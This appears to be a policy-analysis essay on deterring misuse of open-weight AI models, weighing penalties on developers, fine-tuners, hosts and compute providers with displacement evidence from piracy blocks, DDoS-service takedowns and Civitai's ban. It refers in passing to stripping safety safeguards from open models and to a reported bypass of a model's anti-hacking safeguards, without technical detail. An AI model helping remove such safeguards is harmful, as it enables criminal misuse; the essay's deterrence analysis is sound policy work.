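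Advanced chips are scarce, and the United States has power over Nvidia, which designs most of them. That gives it influence over which models companies can train next, but little influence over a criminal who already owns a suitable chip. Cloud computing is less concentrated, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. A state with power over those three could make them check their customers, which would cover most of the market, but smaller rental companies would still have plenty of chips for a model that needs only a few.

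Like the Russian registrar, Hugging Face has a large market share but many possible replacements. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reports that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. He promises that Hugging Face will continue to accept open models from every developer and that users will not need Nvidia's chips.

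If the sale goes through, the American government will have more influence over the host. Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced chips in some countries, so officials could link those licences to how Hugging Face moderates its models. Victims could not automatically collect from Nvidia, since a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, but Nvidia would have an expensive purchase to protect. But Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep as many of those models available as possible. The sale would not help Hugging Face tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, so in the invented case the host's chance of compliance would stay at 0.90.

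Payment companies may be able to influence the fine-tuner. Pressure from payment processors led the model-sharing site Civitai to ban models of real people. Suppose a payment company closed the fine-tuner's donation account, and donations fell from $50,000 a year to $4,000. The expected penalty of $5,000, previously too small to deter the fine-tuner, would now exceed the gain. Closing the account would not stop someone who uploads models for fun or reputation, and supporters could switch to cryptocurrency.

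### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The American government can reach a domestic company that keeps its weights private within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. The directive meant that Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

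Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the case as the first known time the United States has applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had issued the directive because officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic complied, although it said that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according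 to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). That commentary argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere.

Officials knew who Anthropic was, had power over it and could do it great damage. Anthropic could comply by turning off its own service. If it had published the weights, it could not have complied. But American customers, whom the order did not target, lost access to the models along with foreign customers.

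It is uncertain whether the directive was lawful. Export rules usually cover goods or technology that cross a border, but Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers and only the answers went to users. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, potential access alone does not count as receiving technology under the regulations. The regulations also exempt the machine-readable form of software from the rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The government might argue that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities, so access amounts to receiving the model. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if that reasoning holds, officials could apply it to many other cloud AI services.

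Anthropic obeyed before any court had ruled. A large company with much to lose may follow a legally doubtful order because disobeying seems riskier. This makes such a company easier to reach, and also makes it easier for officials to misuse their power.

### What export and sanctions law cannot stop

Those powers are much weaker against published weights. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that American firms generally may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. As Stout explains, listing a developer restricts what people may send it, but does not prevent an American from downloading a model it has published. Export rules also generally exclude software that anyone can obtain freely.

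In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it did not cover open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send a private model of that size to a single customer abroad, but not to publish one for the whole world. By the summer of 2026 the department was not enforcing the control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The same article explains that open models had escaped licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on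 physical goods.

Sanctions have a different gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which most American sanctions rest, exempts the exchange of informational materials, such as books and films, with people in sanctioned countries. Courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects the same problem for any attempt to ban a free model file, and thinks that restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court. Courts would therefore be more likely to let the government stop an American company from selling a sanctioned developer a paid hosting account than to let it stop people from downloading the developer's model.

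The threat of sanctions or a place on the Entity List can still be useful if it persuades a developer to test and filter its next model. But once the state has imposed every penalty it has, it can influence the developer only by offering to lift some of them.

### Threatening the developer's government

A deterrer that can't reach a foreign developer might threaten the developer's government instead. The political scientists Boaz Atzili and Wendy Pearlman study a similar situation they call triadic deterrence, in which one state threatens another to make it stop an armed group from launching attacks from its territory.

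A 2012 article on Israel's threats against its neighbours argued that their success depended less on Israel's military advantage than on how firmly the threatened government controlled its country. In the 1960s, when Syria had a series of coups, Israeli reprisals did not stop its governments from backing Palestinian raids. After Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970 and built a much stronger regime, he kept the border with Israel mostly quiet. Punishing a weak government can also weaken it further, leaving it less able to stop such raids.

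By this standard, China's government is a suitable target, since it could almost certainly prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model. But it might not want to, because it would lose the commercial and political benefits of supplying much of the world's open AI. It could instead retaliate against the United States with trade restrictions of its own. A threat would have to harm China more than losing those benefits would, and Chinese officials would have to believe that the threat would end if they complied.

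If the fine-tuner lives in a country whose police cannot investigate computer crime, threatening that country's government would achieve nothing. Training its investigators would probably help more.

American officials and scholars had a related debate about nuclear terrorism. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold the country "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material. The same year, the former diplomat Robert Gallucci proposed threatening retaliation even against states that let material leak by accident. He argued that the United States could not deter the terrorists themselves or be sure of intercepting a bomb.

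Extending the threat to accidents would give careless states a reason to guard their material, but few people would believe that the United States would attack Russia over stolen uranium. A government that discovered a theft might also hide it for fear of punishment, just when other countries most needed its help to recover the material.

The threat of punishment can encourage concealment with AI too. If China expected sanctions whenever criminals misused a Chinese model, its officials and laboratories would have little reason to share evidence of misuse. A state could reduce this problem by promising leniency to those who report misuse promptly. The origin of an open model is usually easier to establish than that of nuclear material, because anyone can compare a stripped copy with the original. But developers publish weights on purpose, for users who are mostly lawful, whereas a government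 that fails to guard its uranium loses something it meant to keep. Even a strong case for punishing nuclear negligence therefore would not justify punishing a country for every crime committed with its companies' models.

### Whether it is fair to punish those within reach

In the invented case, the host and the compute provider are the easiest parties to reach, but before any warning they are also among the least to blame. Punishing them because the criminals got away looks like fining a burglar's landlord. *Beware of the Watchdog*, a paper on the liability of auditors, corporate lawyers and securities analysts, questions targeting such intermediaries instead of the primary wrongdoers. It argues that holding these gatekeepers liable can be morally objectionable, both because it is unfair and because of its consequences.

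One reply is that the state can announce a duty in advance and punish only those who breach it. In many countries, employers must deduct income tax from wages, even though they have done nothing wrong, because the state can reach one employer more easily than a thousand workers. This duty is not seen as a punishment, but an employer that ignores it is at fault and can fairly be fined. Similarly, if a law gave hosts six months' notice that they must test new uploads, a host that made no attempt to would be at fault, even if the criminals were much more to blame.

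A duty is fair only if it concerns something the party controls and a careful party can fulfil it. Announcing it in advance is not enough. If a town announced that everyone living next door to a burglar must pay for the burglaries, the neighbours would still have done nothing wrong. Similarly, suppose a host's test catches 90 per cent of stripped models and no affordable test would have caught the other 10 per cent. The host should owe nothing for the ones it missed, even if the law had announced a fine for each.

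The penalty should also reflect the host's own breach rather than the whole $100 million, because making the host pay for everything the criminals did is much harder to defend. Skipping the tests saves the host $3 million a year, so a fine somewhat larger than that would make complying cheaper, as long as the regulator was nearly certain to notice the breach.

The directive to Anthropic came without such notice. It ordered the company to suspend a service rather than fining it for past conduct, so it could be justified even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. But it still burdened the company and its customers. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but asked for a transparent process set out in statute. Under such a process, the company would have known beforehand what it had to do to avoid a shutdown.

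The state must still look for the criminals even when it places a fair duty on the host. Kraakman describes third-party liability as usually a supplement to deterring wrongdoers directly. If prosecutors gave up on the extortion gang because fining the host was easier, the gang could keep its earnings and spend them on the next attack.

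## Estimating what moves elsewhere after each punishment

If the host in the invented case starts testing uploads, the extortion gang may download the same stripped model from another site. The host would then be obeying the law, but there would be almost as many victims as before. To estimate what a punishment achieves, the deterrer has to subtract the harm that moves elsewhere from the harm prevented at the punished company.

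Displacement can be expressed as the share of prevented harm that returns by another route:

displacement = harm that returns elsewhere ÷ harm that stops at the punished party

Suppose the host's screening stops $25 million of harm a year, but the criminals then cause $15 million of harm with copies from other sites. Displacement is 0.60, and the screening prevents a net $10 million of harm a year.

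Criminals can switch to another supplier, such as a second fine-tuner. Suppliers can move their business to a country where the deterrer has less power. Both can also change methods, for example by editing a model's weights instead of training it, or continue somewhere less visible, such as a private chat group. One punishment can cause several of these moves at once.

### How researchers measure it

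The simplest method is to count activity before and after a punishment, but the count may have been changing anyway. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied services that flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. These attacks follow the school calendar and had been increasing for two years, so the researchers estimated the trend and the usual level for each month, then looked for weeks with far fewer attacks than expected.

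A comparison group makes the estimate more convincing. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts aimed at people searching for attack services. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal and appeared only in Britain. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets kept increasing.

Researchers can also follow the same people to see where they went, or follow the same files. A file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, identifies exact copies even if somebody has renamed them. But compressing or editing a file changes its hash, so matching hashes misses many copies of language models. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original stripped model an average of 2.4 times, mostly in compressed formats.

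Changes of method are easy to miss. After the FBI closed several attack services in December 2018, the number of attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers levelled off. But the attack totals that the services published on their own websites started growing again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that the sellers were switching to networks of hijacked computers. Anyone who counted only the first kind of attack would have overestimated the effect of the FBI's action.

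### Blocking one piracy site or many

In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. The courts added 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. The blocks did not remove any films from the internet, and users could get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

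*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses records from software that volunteers had installed on their computers. It compares heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, whom the blocks would affect less, because the blocks applied to nearly everyone and left no unaffected group. The 2014 data cover 24,620 people, but the data for the earlier blocks are only averages for ten groups.

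Blocking only The Pirate Bay caused no lasting increase in paid streaming. The heaviest users' visits to it fell from 231 a month to 12, but their visits to other sites of the same type rose from 80 to 103, and they used VPNs more.

The displacement estimate of about 0.10 based on those 23 extra visits is probably too low. One visit can lead to several downloads. Most of the lighter users were also visiting these other sites less at the time, and the heaviest users would probably have cut back too without the block, so the real increase was larger than 23.

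Blocking 53 sites worked much better. Visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell, so displacement to them was negative, and affected users used paid streaming 7 to 12 per cent more. Danaher and colleagues caution that the heaviest users were already visiting those unblocked sites less, so their method probably exaggerates the decline. The block of 19 sites also increased paid streaming and VPN use.

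Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the trouble of finding and learning to use a new site. Most users already know another site when one disappears, but when dozens disappear they have to find one that works and risk getting a virus from it. A single host deleting stripped models is like the courts blocking one site in 2012, while several hosts deleting the same files together is closer to the courts blocking dozens in 2014.

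Criminals would probably respond less than film fans did. Film fans who give up piracy can subscribe to Netflix, but an extortion gang has no lawful substitute and can spend a week searching. The piracy studies also cover only a few months after each block, and TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes that some pirates may return to piracy later.

### Closing down sellers of attacks

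The customers of attack services are a better comparison, because they are already breaking the law. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed the largest police operation against these services. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 services, and 25 of them returned under new addresses, half of those within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, typically within two days. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States had fallen from 88 to 69 per cent, which suggests that some sellers had moved part of their business out of American reach.

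The services that returned had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before. But attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent after the first seizures and recovered within about six weeks. The second seizures had almost no effect. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, two of the major sellers survived both operations and stayed about as busy as before.

Police redirected the seized web addresses to a warning page, so the researchers could see who was still trying to reach the services. About a quarter of the 653,000 IP addresses that visited the page had tried more than one seized service. Like the users of The Pirate Bay, those customers already knew of alternatives.

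These recovery times can be turned into rough displacement figures. If a punishment stops some activity for w weeks and all of it then returns, the share of a year's prevented harm that comes back is:

displacement over a year = 1 − w/52

| Action | Initial fall in attacks | Duration | Displacement over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing one large service, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.94 |
| Seizing 48 services, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 0.88 |
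| Seizing 15 web addresses and arresting three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 0.81 |
| Closing a forum's market for attack services, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 0.75 |

The true figures are probably higher, because customers who switched services on the first day caused no measured fall in attacks. But some of the later attacks may have come from new customers who would have started anyway.

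The longest effect came when HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut the section where sellers advertised and banned their adverts. This closed none of the services but made them harder to find. When the FBI closed two of the three largest services in 2018, the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

Police can sometimes take advantage of displacement. When they closed AlphaBay, an online drug market, many of its users moved to a competitor, Hansa, without knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring its server to gather intelligence. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake attack services before the 2022 seizures, expecting displaced customers to try them. The fake services received more than 7,000 visits from people who had just tried a seized site. The agency used these services to warn customers and make them distrust the market.

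### Cutting off payments

After PayPal closed accounts linked to attack services, many sellers began to accept Bitcoin instead. Collier and colleagues report that Brunt and colleagues analysed a leaked database from vDOS, a large attack service, and found that only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably still remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

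Some of the other 89 per cent may have kept buying attacks from a seller that still took PayPal. The 11 per cent therefore measures how many customers vDOS kept, and displacement across the whole market could be much higher. For the fine-tuner in the invented case, the share kept matters more. The earlier assumption that closing a donation account would leave the fine-tuner with 8 per cent of the donations is close to the vDOS figure. But the gang could still use another fine-tuner's model.

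### What happened to Civitai's banned models

The model-sharing site Civitai banned image models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many users had made nonconsensual sexual images of women with these models. The site deleted at least 50,000 of the models.

Two researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had kept a list of the deleted models and their hashes. 404 Media used it to trace more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face about two months later. Both counts are minimums, but they suggest that roughly a tenth of the deleted files had reappeared on one site. The share of the harm that moved could be much larger, because the journalists could not count private copies, and if users saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files might account for most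 of the use. Some former users may also have given up, which could make the share much smaller than a tenth.

The copies were harder to find than the originals. Uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", and users found them through a separate website that matched the old Civitai pages to the new files. After journalists at Transformer sent Hugging Face links to some of these models, Hugging Face removed some of those but did not ban the most active uploaders (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

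Some of the sharing may have moved to 4chan, an anonymous message board. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise there in July and August 2025 and called it "possible displacement". The two-month delay makes the connection uncertain. One 4chan user said that, because a respected maker of such models was American, he shared them only by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. If so, the threat of punishment changed how he distributed the models but did not stop him.

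Users could also undo the ban's effect by switching methods. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual AI images and videos of real people from one 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. About a third were videos. Newer open models can make a video from a single photograph, so people who use them no longer need a model trained on the victim, which is what Civitai had banned. But these tools were improving anyway, and without a similar count from before the ban, nobody can tell how much of this activity the ban caused.

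Another study shows that copying can look like migration. Civitai had already tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that on 24 April a large batch of Civitai image models, advertised for uses that the main hosts prohibit or restrict, appeared on CivArchive, a site with no published content policy. A single bulk import could explain the jump, since CivArchive exists to copy and index other sites' models, though the paper describes it as a rapid migration. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which suggests that their makers did not leave.

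CivArchive kept banned models available. Wang and colleagues found 997 there that Civitai had removed. The archive stores many of its files on Hugging Face, and the researchers traced 3,820 of these to just 424 accounts. Most of the repositories had blank or missing descriptions, so a search for suspicious labels would miss them, but a host could easily find them by checking the archive's links.

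### The release of GLM-5.2

On 13 June 2026, the day after the American directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. It advertised a model that any business could download and use across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the timing was no coincidence.

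That may be true of the advertising, and perhaps of the date. But a model like GLM-5.2 takes far longer than a day to develop, so Z.AI would have had it to release without the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models had grown from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. If their share rose again after June, part of the rise would be a continuation of that trend.

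A better test would copy the design of the piracy study. It would compare businesses that had relied heavily on Anthropic's two models with businesses that had hardly used them, and check whether the first group moved more of its work to GLM-5.2 in the following weeks. If it did, a researcher would still have to find out whether those businesses went back when the government lifted the controls.

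### When the new place is harder to watch

Opponents of AI restrictions sometimes argue that the restrictions drive people to places where nobody supervises them. Whether this makes matters worse depends on how much harm the supervision was preventing. Suppose that criminals attempt 100 frauds through an inference provider, whose filters stop 30, so 70 succeed. A regulator then forces the provider to close. If 60 of the attempts move to the criminals' own computers, where nobody stops them, there are ten fewer successful frauds than before. If 80 move, there are ten more. The closure therefore increases fraud if more than 70 of the 100 attempts move.

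The argument is therefore strongest for inference providers and weaker for hosts, which can't see how people use the models they download. But Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer can study altered versions of its model on public sites, and can watch for misuse of similar closed models to learn what people may be doing with the open one. If altered models were driven into private chat groups, the developer could no longer study them on public sites but could still watch for misuse of closed models.

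### Where activity goes from each link

If a deterrer punishes only one base developer, criminals can use a competitor's model. In August 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed comparably to OpenAI's gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Anyone who lost access to gpt-oss could have switched the same day, so displacement would have been close to 1.

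If a model is well ahead of other open ones, criminals would have to wait for another to match it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found in its second update that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the developer in the invented case takes its precautions and a competitor publishes an equally capable model without them six months later, half of the harm prevented in the first year returns, a displacement of 0.50. Over two years, displacement would be 0.75, because the precautions would have helped for only six of the 24 months. It would be lower if the deterrer could threaten all the leading developers together, as it was when the British courts blocked 53 sites. The competitor's model would be just as public as the first, but its developer might be less willing to share evidence of misuse with the deterrer.

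The evidence for high displacement is strongest for the fine-tuner. Of the more than 1,000 people or groups that 10a Labs found stripping models, 61 per cent had published only one, so removing any one of them would barely affect the supply. Other people had made about 1,800 compressed copies of the 192 models stripped by the most copied producer, and these would remain if that producer disappeared. A displacement of 0.90 means the gang finds a replacement in about five weeks, roughly as long as attacks took to recover after the 2022 seizures. If the gang switches to another public copy, investigators can see that copy as easily as the first. But if the gang strips the model itself, which now takes a single command, investigators may have nothing to see.

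The figure of 0.90 replaces the earlier assumption of a three-month delay, which implied a displacement of 0.75. Restraint by this fine-tuner therefore prevents $8 million of the $80 million of harm that stripping adds each year, instead of $20 million.

The estimate of 0.60 for the host is rather optimistic. It implies that the gang needs about 21 weeks to find the model elsewhere, longer than any of the recoveries in the attack market. If a single host deletes the model, 0.75 to 0.90 seems more likely, because Civitai's users began saving its models before the ban took effect. A figure of 0.60 would be reasonable if several hosts shared the hashes of files they had removed and also looked for compressed versions. Surviving copies would then probably have uninformative names or circulate by torrent, where there is no host to notify.

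There is hardly any evidence on how much activity moves elsewhere when the compute provider is punished. In December 2023 the cloud company OctoML stopped working with Civitai after reports that people were using the site to make images that could amount to child sexual abuse material (Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*). Civitai was still selling image generation in May 2025, when it lost its card payments (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). It must have found another source of computing, so displacement may have been almost complete in that case.

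A displacement of 0.40 is plausible only if the model is too large for ordinary computers and most other providers also check their customers. The earlier estimate of the harm that customer checks would prevent, $10 million, already accounted for criminals who use their own hardware, so the 0.40 covers those who rent chips from another provider. A new rental company would be about as easy to watch as the old one if it keeps records and answers the deterrer's questions, whereas criminals who buy their own chips leave no rental records.

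| Party that acts | Harm prevented at first ($ million a year) | Displacement | Harm prevented after displacement ($ million a year) | Evidence for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | Time for competitors to catch up |
| Fine-tuner | 80 | 0.90 | 8 | Number of fine-tuners and copies, and recovery of attack sellers |
| Host | 25 | 0.60 | 10 | Piracy blocks and Civitai, if several hosts act |
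| Compute provider | 10 | 0.40 | 6 | One case, which suggests a higher figure |

The developer's lead in the last column depends on how soon a competitor publishes. If an equally capable model without the precautions appeared after ten weeks instead of six months, displacement would be about 0.81 and the developer's precautions would prevent less than $8 million of harm, slightly less than the fine-tuner's restraint would. A deterrer could check this before punishing anyone by testing the best models other developers have already published.

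## Combining the tests and setting the penalty

The estimates of harm, compliance and displacement can now go into one sum for each party:

net benefit = (harm prevented at first × chance of compliance × share that does not return) − expected compliance cost

The expected cost is the cost of the precautions multiplied by the chance that the party takes them, because a party that ignores the threat spends nothing. For the host, the benefit is $25 million × 0.90 × 0.40, or $9 million a year. The expected cost is $3 million × 0.90, or $2.7 million, for a net benefit of $6.3 million.

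| Party | Harm prevented at first ($ million) | Chance of compliance | Share that does not return | Expected benefit ($ million) | Expected cost ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 25 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Developer (foreign) | 40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuner | 80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.4 |
| Compute provider | 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 6.4 | −1.6 |
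| Developer (if domestic) | 40 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 19.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |

The host is the best target while the developer is abroad, but a domestic developer overtakes it.

### Which inputs change the answer

If every party were certain to comply, the developer's figure would be 8.0, the fine-tuner's 7.95, the host's 7.0 and the compute provider's −2.0. The first three are close, so their order in the table depends mainly on whom the deterrer can reach. Better reach would not make the compute provider's figure positive, because its checks cost $8 million and prevent only $6 million of harm after accounting for displacement.

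| If this changes | Then |
|---|---|
| The foreign developer's chance of compliance rises above 0.79 | It overtakes the host |
| The host's displacement rises above 0.77 | The foreign developer overtakes it |
| The host's displacement rises above 0.88 | Screening costs more than it saves |
| A competitor matches the developer's model in under 16 weeks | The developer's precautions cost more than they save |
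| The developer's precautions also prevent over $26 million of harm by other groups | The foreign developer overtakes the host |
| Customer checks cost under $6 million and prevent as much harm | Threatening the compute provider becomes worthwhile |

The host's displacement is the most worrying of these inputs. The figure of 0.60 assumes that several hosts act together, but 0.75 to 0.90 seemed more likely for a host acting alone. At 0.75, the host's net benefit falls to $2.9 million, and at 0.90 it is slightly negative. The domestic developer's lead over the host is also too small to rely on, because it would disappear if the host's displacement fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

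### What the sum leaves out

The largest omission is the model's value to lawful users. The calculation assumes that a threatened developer either takes precautions or ignores the threat, but it might stop publishing. Lawful users would then lose $500 million a year, and even if stopping prevented all $90 million of harm, society would be $410 million worse off. A 0.6 per cent chance of that response would cancel the $2.4 million gain from threatening the foreign developer, and a chance of about 2 per cent would cancel the gain from threatening a domestic one.

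If the host deleted every model its test flagged, without checking any by hand, it would remove nearly 24,000 harmless models a year. An average loss of about $300 per model would cancel the benefit of screening.

Retaliation by the developer's government matters for the same reason. A 1 per cent chance of trade measures costing $240 million would cancel the gain from threatening the foreign developer. The sum also omits the deterrer's own costs, and an international investigation of the fine-tuner could easily cost more than $400,000. The investigation might still be worthwhile if a conviction deterred other fine-tuners, a benefit that is also left out of the sum.

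Then there are mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of punishment, explain that wrongly clearing careless parties and wrongly punishing careful ones both weaken deterrence. A party takes precautions when

cost of precautions < (1 − a − b) × p × F

Here a is the chance that the regulator clears a careless party it investigates, b is the chance that it fines a careful party it investigates, p is the chance of an investigation and F is the fine. Suppose the regulator is certain to investigate the host, a is 0.10 and b is 0.20. The fine must then exceed $4.3 million, rather than $3 million, to make screening worthwhile. A careful host would still expect to pay about $860,000 a year in undeserved fines, and a higher fine would increase that amount.

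The rows in the table also can't just be added. If the deterrer threatens both the host and the foreign developer, and their responses are independent, both comply 27 per cent of the time. Their precautions overlap, so in those cases adding the rows counts up to $4 million of benefit twice. Subtracting 27 per cent of that $4 million, about $1.1 million, leaves a combined net benefit of $7.6 million, which is more than the deterrer gets from threatening either alone. With a domestic developer, the combined figure is about $10.5 million. These figures assume that neither party cuts its precautions because the other has added some. Duties on both would prevent that, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among everyone who can reduce the harm.

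### How much blame should count

None of these figures depends on who is at fault. One way to include blame is to use it as a filter that excludes anyone who is not at fault. The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out such a rule in the EU's AI Act. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the invented case, a filter would exclude the host and the compute provider until one of them ignored a duty or a warning. The developer that skipped its precautions would then be the best target, at $2.4 million.

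Blame could instead be a weight, with the net benefit of punishing each party multiplied by a score for its fault. Hilbert grades liability this way. If somebody strips the safeguards from a model that a developer offers through its own service, he would lower the developer's liability and raise that of whoever deployed or used the altered model. But small differences in the scores can decide the result. If the fine-tuner scores 1, the developer 0.5 and the host 0.2, the host comes first with 1.26 and the foreign developer second with 1.20. Raising the developer's score to 0.55 would reverse them. A large enough benefit could also justify punishing the host for almost no fault, as long as its score is above zero.

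American sanctions law mostly uses blame to set the size of the penalty. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose civil penalties on companies that neither knew nor had reason to know they were breaking the rules, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026). Criminal cases usually require proof of a wilful or knowing violation. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), the penalty calculation for a prohibited $10 million transaction that the company had not reported started at $250,000 in an ordinary case. In an "egregious" case, which depended above all on wilfulness and awareness, it started at $20 million under the main sanctions statute.

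That approach lets the state act without proving fault, but a small penalty for a nearly blameless host might be less than the $3 million cost of screening, which would leave the host with no reason to screen. The filter seems better. It is fairer, and if the law already requires hosts to test uploads, the deterrer can still punish those that refuse and aim for the $6.3 million benefit. The seriousness of the breach can affect the size of the fine, as it does under Article 101.

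### How large the penalty should be

Polinsky and Shavell trace the basic formula for a fine back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789:

fine = harm ÷ chance of punishment

If the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of collecting it, the expected fine equals the harm, and an offender gains by breaking the rule only if doing so is worth more than the harm. Suppose the deterrer has a 40 per cent chance of collecting a fine from the foreign developer. Skipping the precautions adds $20 million of harm after displacement, so the fine should be $50 million. Any fine above $30 million would make the precautions, which cost $12 million, cheaper for the developer than the expected fine.

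A regulator that did not account for displacement would base the fine on $40 million of harm and set it at $100 million. A developer unsure how much care the regulator required might then spend up to $40 million to prevent $20 million of harm.

For the fine-tuner, the formula gives $160 million ($8 million ÷ 0.05), far more than someone with $100,000 can pay. Polinsky and Shavell would use fines until the offender's money runs out, then add prison if it would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. They also recognise that people object to very severe penalties for the few offenders who get caught. Fining a company raises a different fairness problem, because shareholders and customers who did nothing wrong may bear part of the fine.

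The state can punish a dangerous act without waiting for harm. Suppose skipping a test creates a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage. A guaranteed $10 million fine for skipping the test gives the developer as much reason to be careful as a guaranteed $1 billion bill after an attack. Few small developers could pay $1 billion, so the fine is a more credible threat.

### Penalties that depend on what each party does

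The law could require hosts to test new uploads and also use notice and removal, under which a host is punished only for ignoring a credible report. The report should identify the file and include evidence of criminal use, and the uploader should be able to appeal. The fine for ignoring a confirmed report should be higher than the fine for skipping a test. Otherwise, a host that had already skipped the test would have little more to lose by ignoring the report.

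A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they meet certain conditions. In February 2026, an Illinois state senator introduced SB 3444, which would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). To qualify, a developer would also have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI supported the approach, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill set "a very weak requirement" in return for "near total protection".

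Weil's objection is convincing. The bill's protection covers negligence, so a developer could publish both documents, carelessly skip the $12 million of precautions and owe nothing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so developers may have to publish much of this material anyway. A better safe harbour would require a developer to remove the safeguards from its own model, measure what the altered model can do, act on the findings and let an outside examiner check the work. The protection would end if the developer hid anything it discovered later.

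Developers also need a reason to report their own breaches. Polinsky and Shavell suggest setting the fine for those who do just below what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. OFAC's guidelines halve the starting penalty for egregious violations that a company discloses itself. That discount encourages disclosure only if the company thinks it has more than an even chance of being caught. If the chance were 30 per cent and the full fine $50 million, keeping quiet would cost the company $15 million on average, while disclosing the violation would cost $25 million.

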